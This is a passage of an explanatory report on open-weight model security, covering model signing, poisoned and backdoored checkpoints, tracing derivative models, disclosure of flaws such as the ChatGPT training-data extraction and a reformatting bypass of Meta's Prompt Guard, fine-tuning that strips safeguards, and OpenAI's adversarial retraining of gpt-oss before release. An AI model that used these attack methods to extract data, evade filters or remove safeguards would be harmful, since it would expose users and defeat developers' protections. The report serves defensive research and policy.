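The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, which also sponsors the linux-distros list, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models in April 2025. Developers from Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer worked on it, and a formal specification followed in June. The tool works in four steps:

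1. It calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and writes them all into a list, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
2. The publisher signs the list. They can use an ordinary key of their own, or Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an identity such as an email account.
3. With Sigstore, the signing also goes into a public log that nobody can quietly edit. PyPI's *Model Signing*, the tool's own page on the index, gives discovery as one reason for the log, since people can look up what has been signed.
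4. A user names the identity they expect, and the tool checks the signature and the files against it (Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*).

If the check succeeds, the user has exactly the files that the holder of that identity signed. An intruder who changed a model on Hugging Face's servers could not produce the publisher's signature for the changed files. The list covers the chat template and the loading code as well as the weights, so the check would detect a later change to any of them.

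Google (2025) goes too far in writing that, if the training infrastructure is not compromised, signing guarantees that each user "can trust the model". The experiments by Souly and colleagues assume sound infrastructure, and the poison arrives in the training text. A developer can sign a poisoned model in good faith, and a dishonest developer can sign one on purpose, just as Jia Tan put genuine signatures on xz.

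A signature also helps only if the user knows who should have signed. One of the accounts Düzgün found had set up twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as a future Qwen. That account could have signed its files with its own valid key. Because a signature covers one exact set of files, anyone who compresses or further trains a model has to sign the new version under their own name.

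### Which of the older projects' practices would help

Quarantine is the easiest practice to borrow, because disabling a repository already works in much the same way. Being able to reverse the decision matters even more for models than for packages, since evidence about weights will nearly always be weak. A single scanner result could be a false alarm, so a hub could copy the rule PyPI's staff considered and hide a model automatically only when two credible sources agree.

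Hiding a compromised release causes two problems that are worse for models than for packages. Many programs download a popular model each time they are installed, so hiding it would break them, as hiding the LiteLLM package did. Hiding a model on one site also may not stop people from downloading it, because they get models from several sites, while nearly everyone gets Python packages from PyPI. Two days after Düzgün's article, KIberblick found that Ollama, a service for running models at home, was still offering a file identical to one that Hugging Face had disabled.

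PyPI's advice to wait a few days before installing anything new would have helped against that malware. One of the attackers uploaded models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then swapped in harmful ones on the 26th. A user who ignored any change less than three days old would probably have avoided the active version. PyPI has refused new files in old releases since July, but a repository's owner on Hugging Face could replace files under an unchanged name. KIberblick recommends recording the exact version and hash of a checked model and sharing only that file. Waiting helps little against poisoned weights, because nobody is likely to find the trigger by chance in three days.

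A provenance attestation for a model could identify the training job, the code version and the dataset hashes. It would help investigators after a compromise, as the attestations for Ultralytics did. But it would be the developer's own account, and an outsider couldn't check it by repeating the training.

Rebuilding from source mostly doesn't carry over to models, because few developers publish everything needed to repeat the training. A rare exception is Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, which published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and everything else needed to resume training. Souly and colleagues used these to replay part of a run with poisoned text mixed in. Even a perfect rebuild would reproduce any poison in the data, just as a rebuild of xz would have reproduced its backdoor.

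Rebuilding does work for the steps after training. Compressing a model or merging two models is arithmetic on files that are often public, and it takes minutes or hours on one computer. Anyone with the same software should be able to repeat it and get the same or nearly the same file. A hub could repeat these steps itself and mark the uploaded files that match. This check would have caught all five of Düzgün's models if their uploaders had named a real original, and it would leave reviewers far fewer weights to examine.

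### Tracing the descendants of a bad checkpoint

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, its developer agrees that it's real, and Hugging Face disables the repository. People using copies are still at risk, and somebody has to find them.

Hugging Face gives investigators a starting point for tracing models derived from a poisoned checkpoint. Uploaders can state which model theirs came from, and the original model's page lists these declared descendants by type, such as compressed copies, adapters, fine-tuned versions and merges with other models. The page would not list an identical file on Ollama or a version that a company fine-tuned privately for its own customers.

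| Descendant | Does it still have the backdoor? | How investigators find it | Who can reach its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Almost certainly, since its weights are nearly the same | Listed | Hugging Face, by disabling it |
| Adapter | Yes, if the user loads it on top of the bad model | Listed | Hugging Face, for anyone who downloads the base model again |
| Fine-tuned version | Unknown; someone has to test it | Listed | Its maker, if still active |
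| Merge | Unknown; someone has to test it | Listed, if the uploader named both models | Its maker, if still active |
| Identical file on Ollama | Yes | By its hash | Ollama's staff |
| Company's private version | Unknown | They can't | Only the company |

The two rows marked unknown because of further training take the longest to resolve. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade under continued clean training, but Microsoft's announcement describes an Anthropic experiment in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. Investigators who know the trigger can try it on each descendant. If they know only that the base model is suspect, they have to rely on the scanners. They also have to repeat the search for each descendant, because a fine-tuned version may have compressed copies of its own.

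The hash search is quick, and KIberblick's reporters have shown that it works. They requested the model's description from Ollama's servers without downloading the model, and the hash matched the one Düzgün had published. Ollama's page showed 173 downloads, in addition to the 2,428 from Hugging Face. But hashes find only exact copies, so changing a single number in the file would have defeated the search.

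The list includes altered models, but only those whose uploaders filled in the field. A model's name can't replace that field, because anyone can put "Qwen" in a name, and four of the five malicious repositories had it in theirs. The list is still better than what Binarly had when it searched Docker Hub for images built on Debian's backdoored ones, because Docker Hub offered no such list.

A hub that finds a descendant may still be unable to reach the people who run it. Hugging Face knows who owns each repository and could write to all the listed owners, much as it promised to contact people affected by the July intrusion. It could also put a warning on each descendant's page, which Binarly's case seemed to call for but nobody did. For users, though, it mostly has only a download count. Gated models are an exception, because their owners receive the username and email address of everyone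 who asks for access. A gate that a developer set up to keep out bad users would then also be the only way to warn legitimate users.

Signed statements could fill some of the gaps in the list. A tool that compresses or fine-tunes a model could record the hash of the file it started from and include it in the signed statement. OpenSSF already has most of the backers such a convention would need, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Attackers would omit or fake the record, but most people who publish derivative models have no reason to hide which model they started from, and they are the ones an investigator would be trying to warn.

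## Fixing a safety flaw in an open-weight model after release

A model can also turn out to be harmful when nobody has tampered with it. Researchers may find that it reveals private text, or that a certain kind of prompt gets it to answer requests it should refuse. The developer then has to correct the model and get the correction to the people who use it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do both, but one that has published the weights can correct the model without being able to replace the copies people have already downloaded.

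### A flaw in ChatGPT, 2023

On 11 July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT repeat text from its training data. Language models memorise some of their training data, which can include people's private details, but ChatGPT had seemed to memorise almost nothing. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a type of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its usual chat style and reproduce training text 150 times as often as normal. The researchers confirmed this by matching its output against nine terabytes of public web text, and recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200.

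The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days, the usual period in software security, before publishing. The flaw stayed private for 140 days after its discovery, although several other people noticed the same odd behaviour in early August without realising that the output was training data.

The wait made sense because OpenAI could protect every ChatGPT user at once by changing the model or blocking the prompts on its servers. But blocking the prompts would leave the memorised data in the model, and the researchers concluded that training a model to act as an assistant doesn't erase such data either.

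In the same study, Nasr and colleagues had nine open models with public training data, including Pythia, each write a billion tokens (pieces of words). Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorised text. The researchers didn't need a special prompt because these models hadn't been trained to act as assistants. They warned the developers of every model they studied. The open models' developers could use the warning when training their next model, but they couldn't recall downloaded copies or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, guarantee that users would adopt an update. Ninety days of secrecy gave OpenAI time to act, but Pythia's users would have had no update to install when it ended.

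### A flaw in Meta's Prompt Guard, 2024

Some flaws in open-weight models do get fixed. In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, a small model that developers place in front of a chatbot to flag prompt attacks in incoming text. Prompt attacks are attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. An attacker may type them directly or hide them in a web page that the chatbot reads.

Within about a week, Aman Priyanshu of the security firm Robust Intelligence found that a simple formatting change made Prompt Guard treat almost all malicious prompts as harmless. According to SC Media, the flaw was reported to Meta and posted as a public issue on GitHub, so there was no embargo. Priyanshu's blog post followed, and OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) recorded the flaw on 29 July. Meta reportedly acknowledged the flaw and began working on a fix.

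The replacement, Llama Prompt Guard 2, has a licence dated 5 April 2025, so users waited at least eight months. Meta's description of the model on Hugging Face, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, lists the changes. The new version splits text into tokens in a way that resists the kind of reformatting Priyanshu had reported. Meta also used a new training objective and more training data, including attacks its own testers had tried on earlier versions.

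On its private benchmark, Meta set each filter to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured how many attacks it caught. The old filter caught 21.2% and the new one 97.5%. Meta credits the improvement mainly to the new objective. It gives no separate result for reformatted prompts, so the figures don't show how well the reported flaw was fixed. The gain was smaller on AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents work on tasks while under attack, where the share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2%.

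Meta's developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to migrate to the new filter, which it calls a "drop-in replacement". That is nearly true, but programs that relied on the old filter's separate label for injections, meaning instructions hidden in outside text, need changing because the new filter doesn't have that label.

Meta released the correction as a new model and left the old one online. Google instead kept the same name for Gemma 4, an open-weight chat model, while correcting its chat template several times between May and July 2026, according to a change log reproduced by Palo Alto Networks, a security firm. These were ordinary bug fixes, but a developer could deliver a safety fix the same way, for example by changing the standing instructions in the template.

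Repairing a model in place reaches anyone whose software fetches the latest files, even if they never hear about the repair. It doesn't reach people who have pinned a version, as KIberblick advised after attackers swapped harmful templates into harmless models, or people who use compressed copies in the GGUF format, which contain their own copy of the template. Releasing the repaired model under a new name protects existing users from unwanted changes but leaves them with the flaw until they switch.

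### How many people switched

Hugging Face's download counts give a rough idea of whether users moved to the new filter. Meta's record for the old filter, *Prompt Guard 86M*, shows that it was still available in September 2026, at least 17 months after the date on the new filter's licence.

| | Prompt Guard | Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M version) |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2024 | April 2025 at the earliest |
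| Attacks caught with 1% false alarms | 21.2% | 97.5% |
| Downloads | 4,494,080 | 18,649 |
| Period | Not stated; recorded 9 September 2026 | Previous month; recorded 14 April 2026 |

If the old filter's figure also covers one month, people and programs downloaded it about 240 times as often as the new one. If it covers everything since July 2024, the old filter averaged about 175,000 downloads a month, still more than nine times the new one's figure.

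Neither ratio measures the number of users. A program that downloads the filter each time it starts can add thousands of downloads, so a few companies might account for most of the old filter's total. The new filter may also have become more popular between April and September, and some users may have chosen its smaller 22M version. But the gap is very large, so it is more likely that most users never switched.

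Getting users to adopt a fixed filter should have been easy, because people who install a filter want it to work, whereas some people choose a chat model because it answers harmful requests. Clear examples of a chat model reissued solely to fix a safety flaw are hard to find, so it is difficult to say how much lower uptake would be.

The old filter is gated, so Meta has a list of people it could have warned. It could also have announced a date for closing the old repository, giving people time to change any programs that fetch the filter automatically.

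Software users can wait a long time for fixes too. *Aftershock* (2026) follows repairs from the Linux kernel into Android. Of 201 cases in which a fix reached a branch of Android's code, 79 (39.3%) took more than 30 days, including 51 (25.4%) that took more than 60. Fixes took longer to reach phones. In a small sample of eight fixes for Google's Pixel phones, all took more than 60 days and four took more than 180. But Google is responsible for sending those updates, while nobody is responsible for updating model weights that people have already downloaded.

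### Old copies and derivative models

A licence could in principle require people to stop using a flawed version. Under the terms for Prompt Guard and other Llama models, anyone whose licence ends must delete the files. But Meta can end the licence only if the user breaks its terms, and running an outdated model doesn't break them. A licence that required users to update within, say, 90 days would give careful companies a reason to do so. It would have no effect on people who want the flaw, and it would give the developer control over users' machines, which many of them chose open weights to avoid.

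Derivative models are harder to repair, partly because Hugging Face's list of each model's descendants is incomplete. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the site's models name no parent. The paper describes a tool that compares samples of two models' weights to determine whether one came from the other. Traces of the parent's weights can survive further training, merging and compression, so a hub could use the tool to find unlisted descendants of a flawed model. The paper treats a false claim of descent as the tool's worst possible mistake, but that mistake would do less harm if the hub only suggested privately that someone test their model.

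The owners of these models need a warning because an attack on the original is likely to work on their models too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that harmful prompts designed for a base model transfer better to models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed for unrelated models do. A published attack that works on a popular base model is therefore also a fairly good attack on its descendants, most of which nobody will repair.

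There may be a cheaper way to repair them than repeating the extra training. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) starts by subtracting the weights of the original base model from those of the fine-tuned one. What remains is the change that the fine-tuning made, and adding it to a newer version of the base model gives an approximate new derivative:

new derivative ≈ new base + (old derivative − old base)

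The researchers transferred changes in this way between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. The method needs no training data, so a hub's staff could apply it to a public derivative even if its maker had disappeared. But the old and new base models must be built alike, and somebody has to test the result. The method would also carry over any damage that fine-tuning had done to the old model's safeguards. The researchers wanted to save the cost of retraining, and whether the method would carry a safety repair into a derivative is a separate question.

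### Fine-tuning removes safeguards

Developers usually make a chat model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests, and would normally fix a safety flaw with more training of the same kind. Anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including versions with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Current defences that developers add after the main training largely failed. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that all 21 models were vulnerable to tampering. The team adjusted its attacks to each model, which matters because a defence can look strong against a badly set-up attack.

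Users can also remove safeguards by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) protected models with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. When they trained those models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that trains a corrected checkpoint on its own documents could lose the correction without noticing. To catch this, it would have to repeat the safety tests after each round of training, so it would need to know what the original flaw was.

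A repair made by further training protects only people who want it and don't alter the repaired model. It still helps most users of a customer-service chatbot, who can't retrain the model because they don't have its weights, if the company running it installs the update.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make safeguards last by changing what the model learned in the first place. They worked with biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless related knowledge as a stand-in. Their method had two stages:

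1. A simple program searched every training document for terms from a list drawn up with the help of another language model. It passed documents with fewer than two of these terms, about nine in ten.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training text.

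The researchers trained several models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and mostly failed. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering held up more than ten times as long. Training on ordinary text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

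The result has important limits:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that it found through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and not for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate.
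- The models were small, had no chat training and answered multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows how well the result would hold for a much larger model that can use tools.
- The researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, since someone who can run 100 can cheaply run thousands more. They think good training data would be the bigger obstacle. Building the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect.

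Adding documents with false information about the topic gave no convincing extra protection and often improved the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

Filtering training data cannot fix a model that has already been released. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release would have to train a new model from scratch and persuade people to switch to it, while the old one remained available. Developers therefore have reason to filter more carefully before release, when filtering can still affect every copy.

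### Where to report a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model often doesn't know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted such reports. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, had 53.

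Developers also rarely seem to pass reports to their competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects several models. The person who found it has to fill in a separate form for each company and may stop after the first.

The main proposals for fixing this date from 2025 and borrow from software security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends three of them:

- a standard form for flaw reports, so that every recipient gets the information it needs
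- rules for testing, with legal protection ("safe harbour") for researchers who follow them in good faith
- a shared coordination centre that forwards each report to everyone who has subscribed to its subject; Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity

Researchers need legal protection because a company's terms of use may forbid the testing needed to find a flaw. People who study open weights on their own computers face less legal risk because they don't need access to anyone else's servers, but the model's licence may still restrict them.

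FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built, would supply the form and part of the routing. The reporter answers six required questions and can add more detail. The software then creates a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. If the reporter agrees, it sends the report to the developers, security bodies and databases the reporter selects. It keeps no copy, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. Its partners included Hugging Face, CERT/CC and MITRE. When the team presented it in mid-2026, it was still a demonstration, though several organisations had promised to connect their own systems.

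FLARE-AI sends a report to the developer of the affected model that the reporter names, but not to the makers of models derived from it. Longpre and colleagues defer flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work, although these are the hardest part of the problem for open weights.

### Whether a model flaw should get a CVE number

Security tools compare the software on a company's machines with the CVE catalogue and warn about known flaws. A similar entry for the flaw in the old Prompt Guard could have alerted companies that still used it.

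Organisations that assign CVE numbers generally don't give them to model behaviour. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other model behaviour from its CVE policy and sends such reports elsewhere. It mostly assigns numbers to security flaws in software it distributes, since users don't have to act on flaws in its servers. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers belong to discrete weaknesses that someone can fix. It says all machine-learning models are open to certain attacks, so nobody would learn anything new from a CVE for one model. The CVE programme has been working with AI companies, but its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* deals with the many software flaws found with their models.

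NVIDIA's argument works for memorisation, which affects every large language model to some degree. It is weaker for Prompt Guard, because a particular version had a specific weakness and the developer published a replacement. Under NVIDIA's test, that flaw seems to deserve a CVE number. Assigning CVEs to every successful jailbreak would overwhelm a catalogue that already struggles with the volume of kernel bugs, but limiting them to flaws with a corrected version to install would produce few entries, each useful to people running the flawed version.

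No shared centre for model flaws was clearly running by late 2026. CERT/CC comes closest, because it accepts reports about any maker's systems, can contact several companies at once and has begun to handle AI-related vulnerabilities. The American government has also promoted Gold Eagle, an AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse that appears to be meant for software rather than models. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

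### Who could use an early warning

Nasr and colleagues waited 90 days, a period that is already becoming less common in software. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, in response to AI tools that find flaws quickly. Distributions get at most 14 days on the linux-distros list. All these periods rest on the assumption that someone will use the time to prepare a fix and that users will install it.

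Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026, the non-profit AI evaluator Transluce generally gives developers up to 60 days' private notice of a security vulnerability, a category it limits to clear, exploitable flaws with a feasible technical fix. It may also warn the platforms that host an affected model. For other harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or flattery, it decides case by case, considering whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. It may withhold dangerous details indefinitely, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch.

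This is a better starting point for open weights than a fixed number of days, but it doesn't settle whom to warn. Three groups could act on the warning.

**Hosting companies** run open models on their own servers and sell access to them. Like OpenAI with ChatGPT, they can replace the weights or add a filter to protect all their customers, who don't have to do anything. They therefore have the strongest claim to early notice of a flaw. Adding a filter might take them a few days.

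Hubs can't repair a model, but they can prepare warnings for the owners of listed derivatives, as they could for a poisoned checkpoint. They would need only the model's name, the affected versions and the severity, and withholding the attack itself would reduce the damage from a leak.

Makers of popular derivatives can rebuild their models once a corrected base model exists. Only a few should be on the advance-notice list, chosen much as linux-distros chooses its members, because telling everyone who has uploaded a derivative would be the same as publishing the flaw.

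People who run a model at home can't be on any such list. Keeping a flaw secret helps them only if a corrected version is ready when the flaw becomes public and they install it.

The right rule therefore depends on what the recipients could do in the meantime:

| Flaw | Who can act before publication | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| In the loading code or template | Developer, hosting companies, hubs | A normal software embargo of up to 14 days once a fix is ready |
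| In a separate filter, as with Prompt Guard | Developer, hosting companies | The same, but publish sooner if users can protect themselves another way |
| In the weights, where a filter can block the attack | Hosting companies | One or two weeks to add the filter, then publish the flaw but not the working prompts |
| In the weights, where nobody can block or remove it | Nobody | Publish a general warning at once and withhold the dangerous details |
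| Behaviour that harms users and is of no use to attackers | Users, by choosing another model | Publish at once |

In the third case, the one or two weeks should start when hosting companies receive the report, not when a corrected checkpoint is ready. Meta needed at least eight months to replace a small filter. Waiting that long for new weights would leave people exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently, and the download figures suggest that few would switch to them afterwards.

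Publishing the Prompt Guard flaw immediately was reasonable by this standard. Attackers learned about the weakness, but developers also learned that they couldn't rely on the filter alone, and they could add other checks without waiting for Meta. A 14-day or even a 90-day embargo would have ended long before there was a replacement.

Withholding working prompts resembles the kernel developers' rule that reproducers stay private. Their rule is easier to apply because a reproducer loses most of its value as people update their machines, whereas a prompt that works on released weights will keep working on every unmodified copy. This is a reason to keep the most dangerous prompts private permanently.

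But makers of derivatives need a way to check whether their own models are affected, and a vague warning won't give them one. The developer could run the test for them, or give the prompts privately to makers who can show that they are responsible for a model in use. Either arrangement is slow and depends on the developer's cooperation. CERT/CC or a similar body could hold the test instead, which would also help when the developer has lost interest in an old model.

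Most owners of derivative models would still first learn of the flaw from the public announcement, because so many derivatives are published without the name of their parent model. The announcement should list the names and hashes of all affected checkpoints, so that the owner of a renamed copy can at least compare the files.

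## Deciding whether to release an open-weight model

Developers can rarely fix an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so they need to find its worst problems before releasing it. Debian and Linux kernel developers also hold back a release until it is ready, and do so largely in public.

### How software projects hold a release

Debian's developers publish a new stable version roughly every two years. For months beforehand, they restrict changes to the testing branch, a process they call a freeze. For version 13 ("trixie"), released on 9 August 2025, the release team tightened the restrictions in four stages.

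| From (2025) | Stage | What developers could still change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Transition and toolchain freeze | Most things, but no disruptive changes and nothing in the tools that build other packages without approval |
| 15 April | Soft freeze | Small, targeted fixes; no new packages |
| 15 May | Hard freeze | The same, but the release team reviews changes to the most important packages and to those without automatic tests |
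| 27 July | Full freeze | Only changes the release team has reviewed |

The freeze gives people time to find and fix release-critical bugs. Under Debian's *Release Critical Issues for trixie*, a bug is release-critical if it opens a security hole, destroys data, makes the package mostly unusable or breaks unrelated software. Breaking any of several dozen specific rules also counts, the first of which is that everything in the archive's main section must be free software. Maintainers can also declare their own package unfit for release. The list opens with a note that nobody has updated it for trixie.

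Anyone can report a bug in Debian's public tracker. The package's maintainer decides how severe it is, unless the release team has ruled that problems of that kind are release-critical, as a developer explained in *RC and bug severities* (2009). A package with a release-critical bug must either be removed from the release or delay it, according to Debian's *Policies Overview*. Software removes most of these packages automatically, after a warning, along with any packages that depend on them. It does not remove "key" packages, so a release-critical bug in one can delay the release of the whole operating system.

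A developer who wants to make a late change files a public request with the exact differences, the reason and the evidence that the fix works, and the release team decides whether to allow it. Release managers can make exceptions and exempt a bug from the rules, but an exception for one package doesn't set a precedent for another. The team's website lists the criteria, the packages that fail them and its announcements, so an outsider can usually find out why a package is missing.

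The kernel's method is simpler. When the merge window closes, Torvalds publishes a release candidate, a test version that anyone can run, and then another about once a week, usually seven or eight in all. Developers use the public mailing lists to report regressions, things that worked in the previous version and no longer do. Torvalds alone decides when the version is good enough, and he can add a week if too much is still changing. He sometimes releases it with known regressions because, according to the newcomers' guide, changes pile up for the next version while everyone waits, and that version then breaks more.

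Both methods rely on the public testing the actual product before its official release, and on later fixes for whatever testers missed. Debian's release team, for example, has planned five updates to trixie between September 2026 and May 2027. Neither practice works for open weights. Anyone who can test downloadable weights already has the model, so publishing a release candidate would amount to releasing the model.

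### BLOOM: a thousand volunteers and a licence

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that Hugging Face helped start, released the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM in July 2022. They trained it on a French public supercomputer. Members worked in groups on data, training, evaluation and legal questions, and drew up an ethical charter with values such as openness, inclusivity and responsibility. They published the training code and much of the data.

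BigScience set out to build an open model, so its members mainly had to decide what terms to publish it under. They wrote a licence that anyone can accept but that forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice, predicting whether a person will commit a crime, or spreading false information to harm someone. Anyone who publishes a derivative has to pass on the same restrictions, so the makers of derivatives at least learn what the original developers were worried about.

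The licence is hard to enforce because BigScience was never incorporated, so it is unclear who would sue a user who broke the terms. It also will not deter someone planning a crime. BLOOM shows that a large volunteer collaboration can agree on rules and finish a model. It is weak evidence that such a group could decide against publishing, because the members had joined to publish and developers weren't yet routinely testing whether models could help someone make a weapon.

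### gpt-oss: one company and a simulated attacker

OpenAI ran safety tests before it released gpt-oss, in two sizes, on 5 August 2025. It had planned the release for June but postponed it because its researchers had found "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). In July, about a week before the new date, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, postponed it again to allow more safety tests. Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

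The tests are the subject of Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open models had mostly measured how often the model refused dangerous requests, which says little about a model that anyone can retrain. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained the larger version of gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch. They worked in two stages:

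1. They rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests. It soon refused almost nothing, and its general abilities were intact.
2. They trained one copy further on biology, with a web browser and with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes for it to find. They trained another copy on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

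They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open models from Chinese companies. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of danger set by its own rules. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
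| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1; the other two not tested |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Three points worse | Not compared |
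| Break-ins on five simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the retrained versions were below High. The comparison was in one way unfair to gpt-oss, because nobody had retrained the three rival models, and retraining would probably have improved their results.

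The results have weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training sets were small and their tools basic, and they didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. The hacking copy failed mainly through general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach, which someone else's software might correct. The hacking results also go out of date quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI's agents were finding hundreds of ways to become root on Linux, so a developer who tested a current model this way would probably see some scores above zero.

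The release also depended on what competitors did. SecureBio had found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek R1, the most capable open model it could compare. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes follow-up tests in which the new models were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, and concludes that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models could do. That is a fair account of the added risk, but a developer who reasons this way lets the least careful competitor set the standard. OpenAI's researchers themselves warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

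OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI systems, to review the method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. In response, it added a protocol test whose answers weren't already online, updated an old virology test and tried harder to get good results out of the model.

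OpenAI gave its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test repeated with software that makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little more from it.
- They wanted OpenAI to compare refusals by open and closed models. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly refused the harmless substitute questions in most of the tests anyway.
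- They wanted the test on published lab protocols dropped from the criteria for High, because it was a poor guide to real laboratory problems. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.

The dispute over lab protocols mattered most. gpt-oss answered factual questions well but was poor at finding errors in protocols, and this weakness was a main reason for rating it below High. Keeping the disputed test therefore made the release easier to justify, though OpenAI might well have reached the same conclusion without it, because the model also fell short of experts on the unpublished protocols. Readers can debate this only because OpenAI published the objection. The card doesn't describe the eight less urgent recommendations that the company also didn't follow.

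The reviewers influenced the tests but not the decision. OpenAI could have released the model even if all three had opposed it.

### Apertus 1.5: two universities and a supercomputing centre

On 24 July 2026 the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus 1.5. It comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and, unlike the first version, can handle images as well as text (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). CSCS (2026) describes it as one of the largest fully open language models. Outsiders can inspect its training data, its code and how it was developed.

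Publishing this much lets other people investigate. If researchers found a backdoor in Apertus and knew the trigger phrase, they could search the training data for it, find out which web pages it came from and warn other developers who had used the same pages. Only OpenAI's staff could do this for gpt-oss.

It is harder to tell how the Swiss institutions reached their decision. They announced the release jointly, so presumably they approved it jointly. The Swiss AI Initiative, through which they work, has a steering committee, and EPFL's *Apertus* lists Martin Jaggi, a professor of machine learning, as a member. But an outsider can't easily find out whether the committee voted, what would have made it refuse or whether anyone objected. Debian's release team publishes all of this even for ordinary packages such as text editors. OpenAI published much less about its model than the Swiss institutions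 did about theirs, but more about the arguments before release.

### Is a model without its training data free software?

Debian's developers have argued about how much a model's developer must publish before Debian can distribute the model. Everything in Debian's main section must meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which require, among other things, that users get the source code and that the licence not forbid particular uses. It is clear what counts as source code for an ordinary program, but Debian's developers disagree about models. Some think the weights are enough, because people can modify a model by training it further. Others think the training data is the real source.

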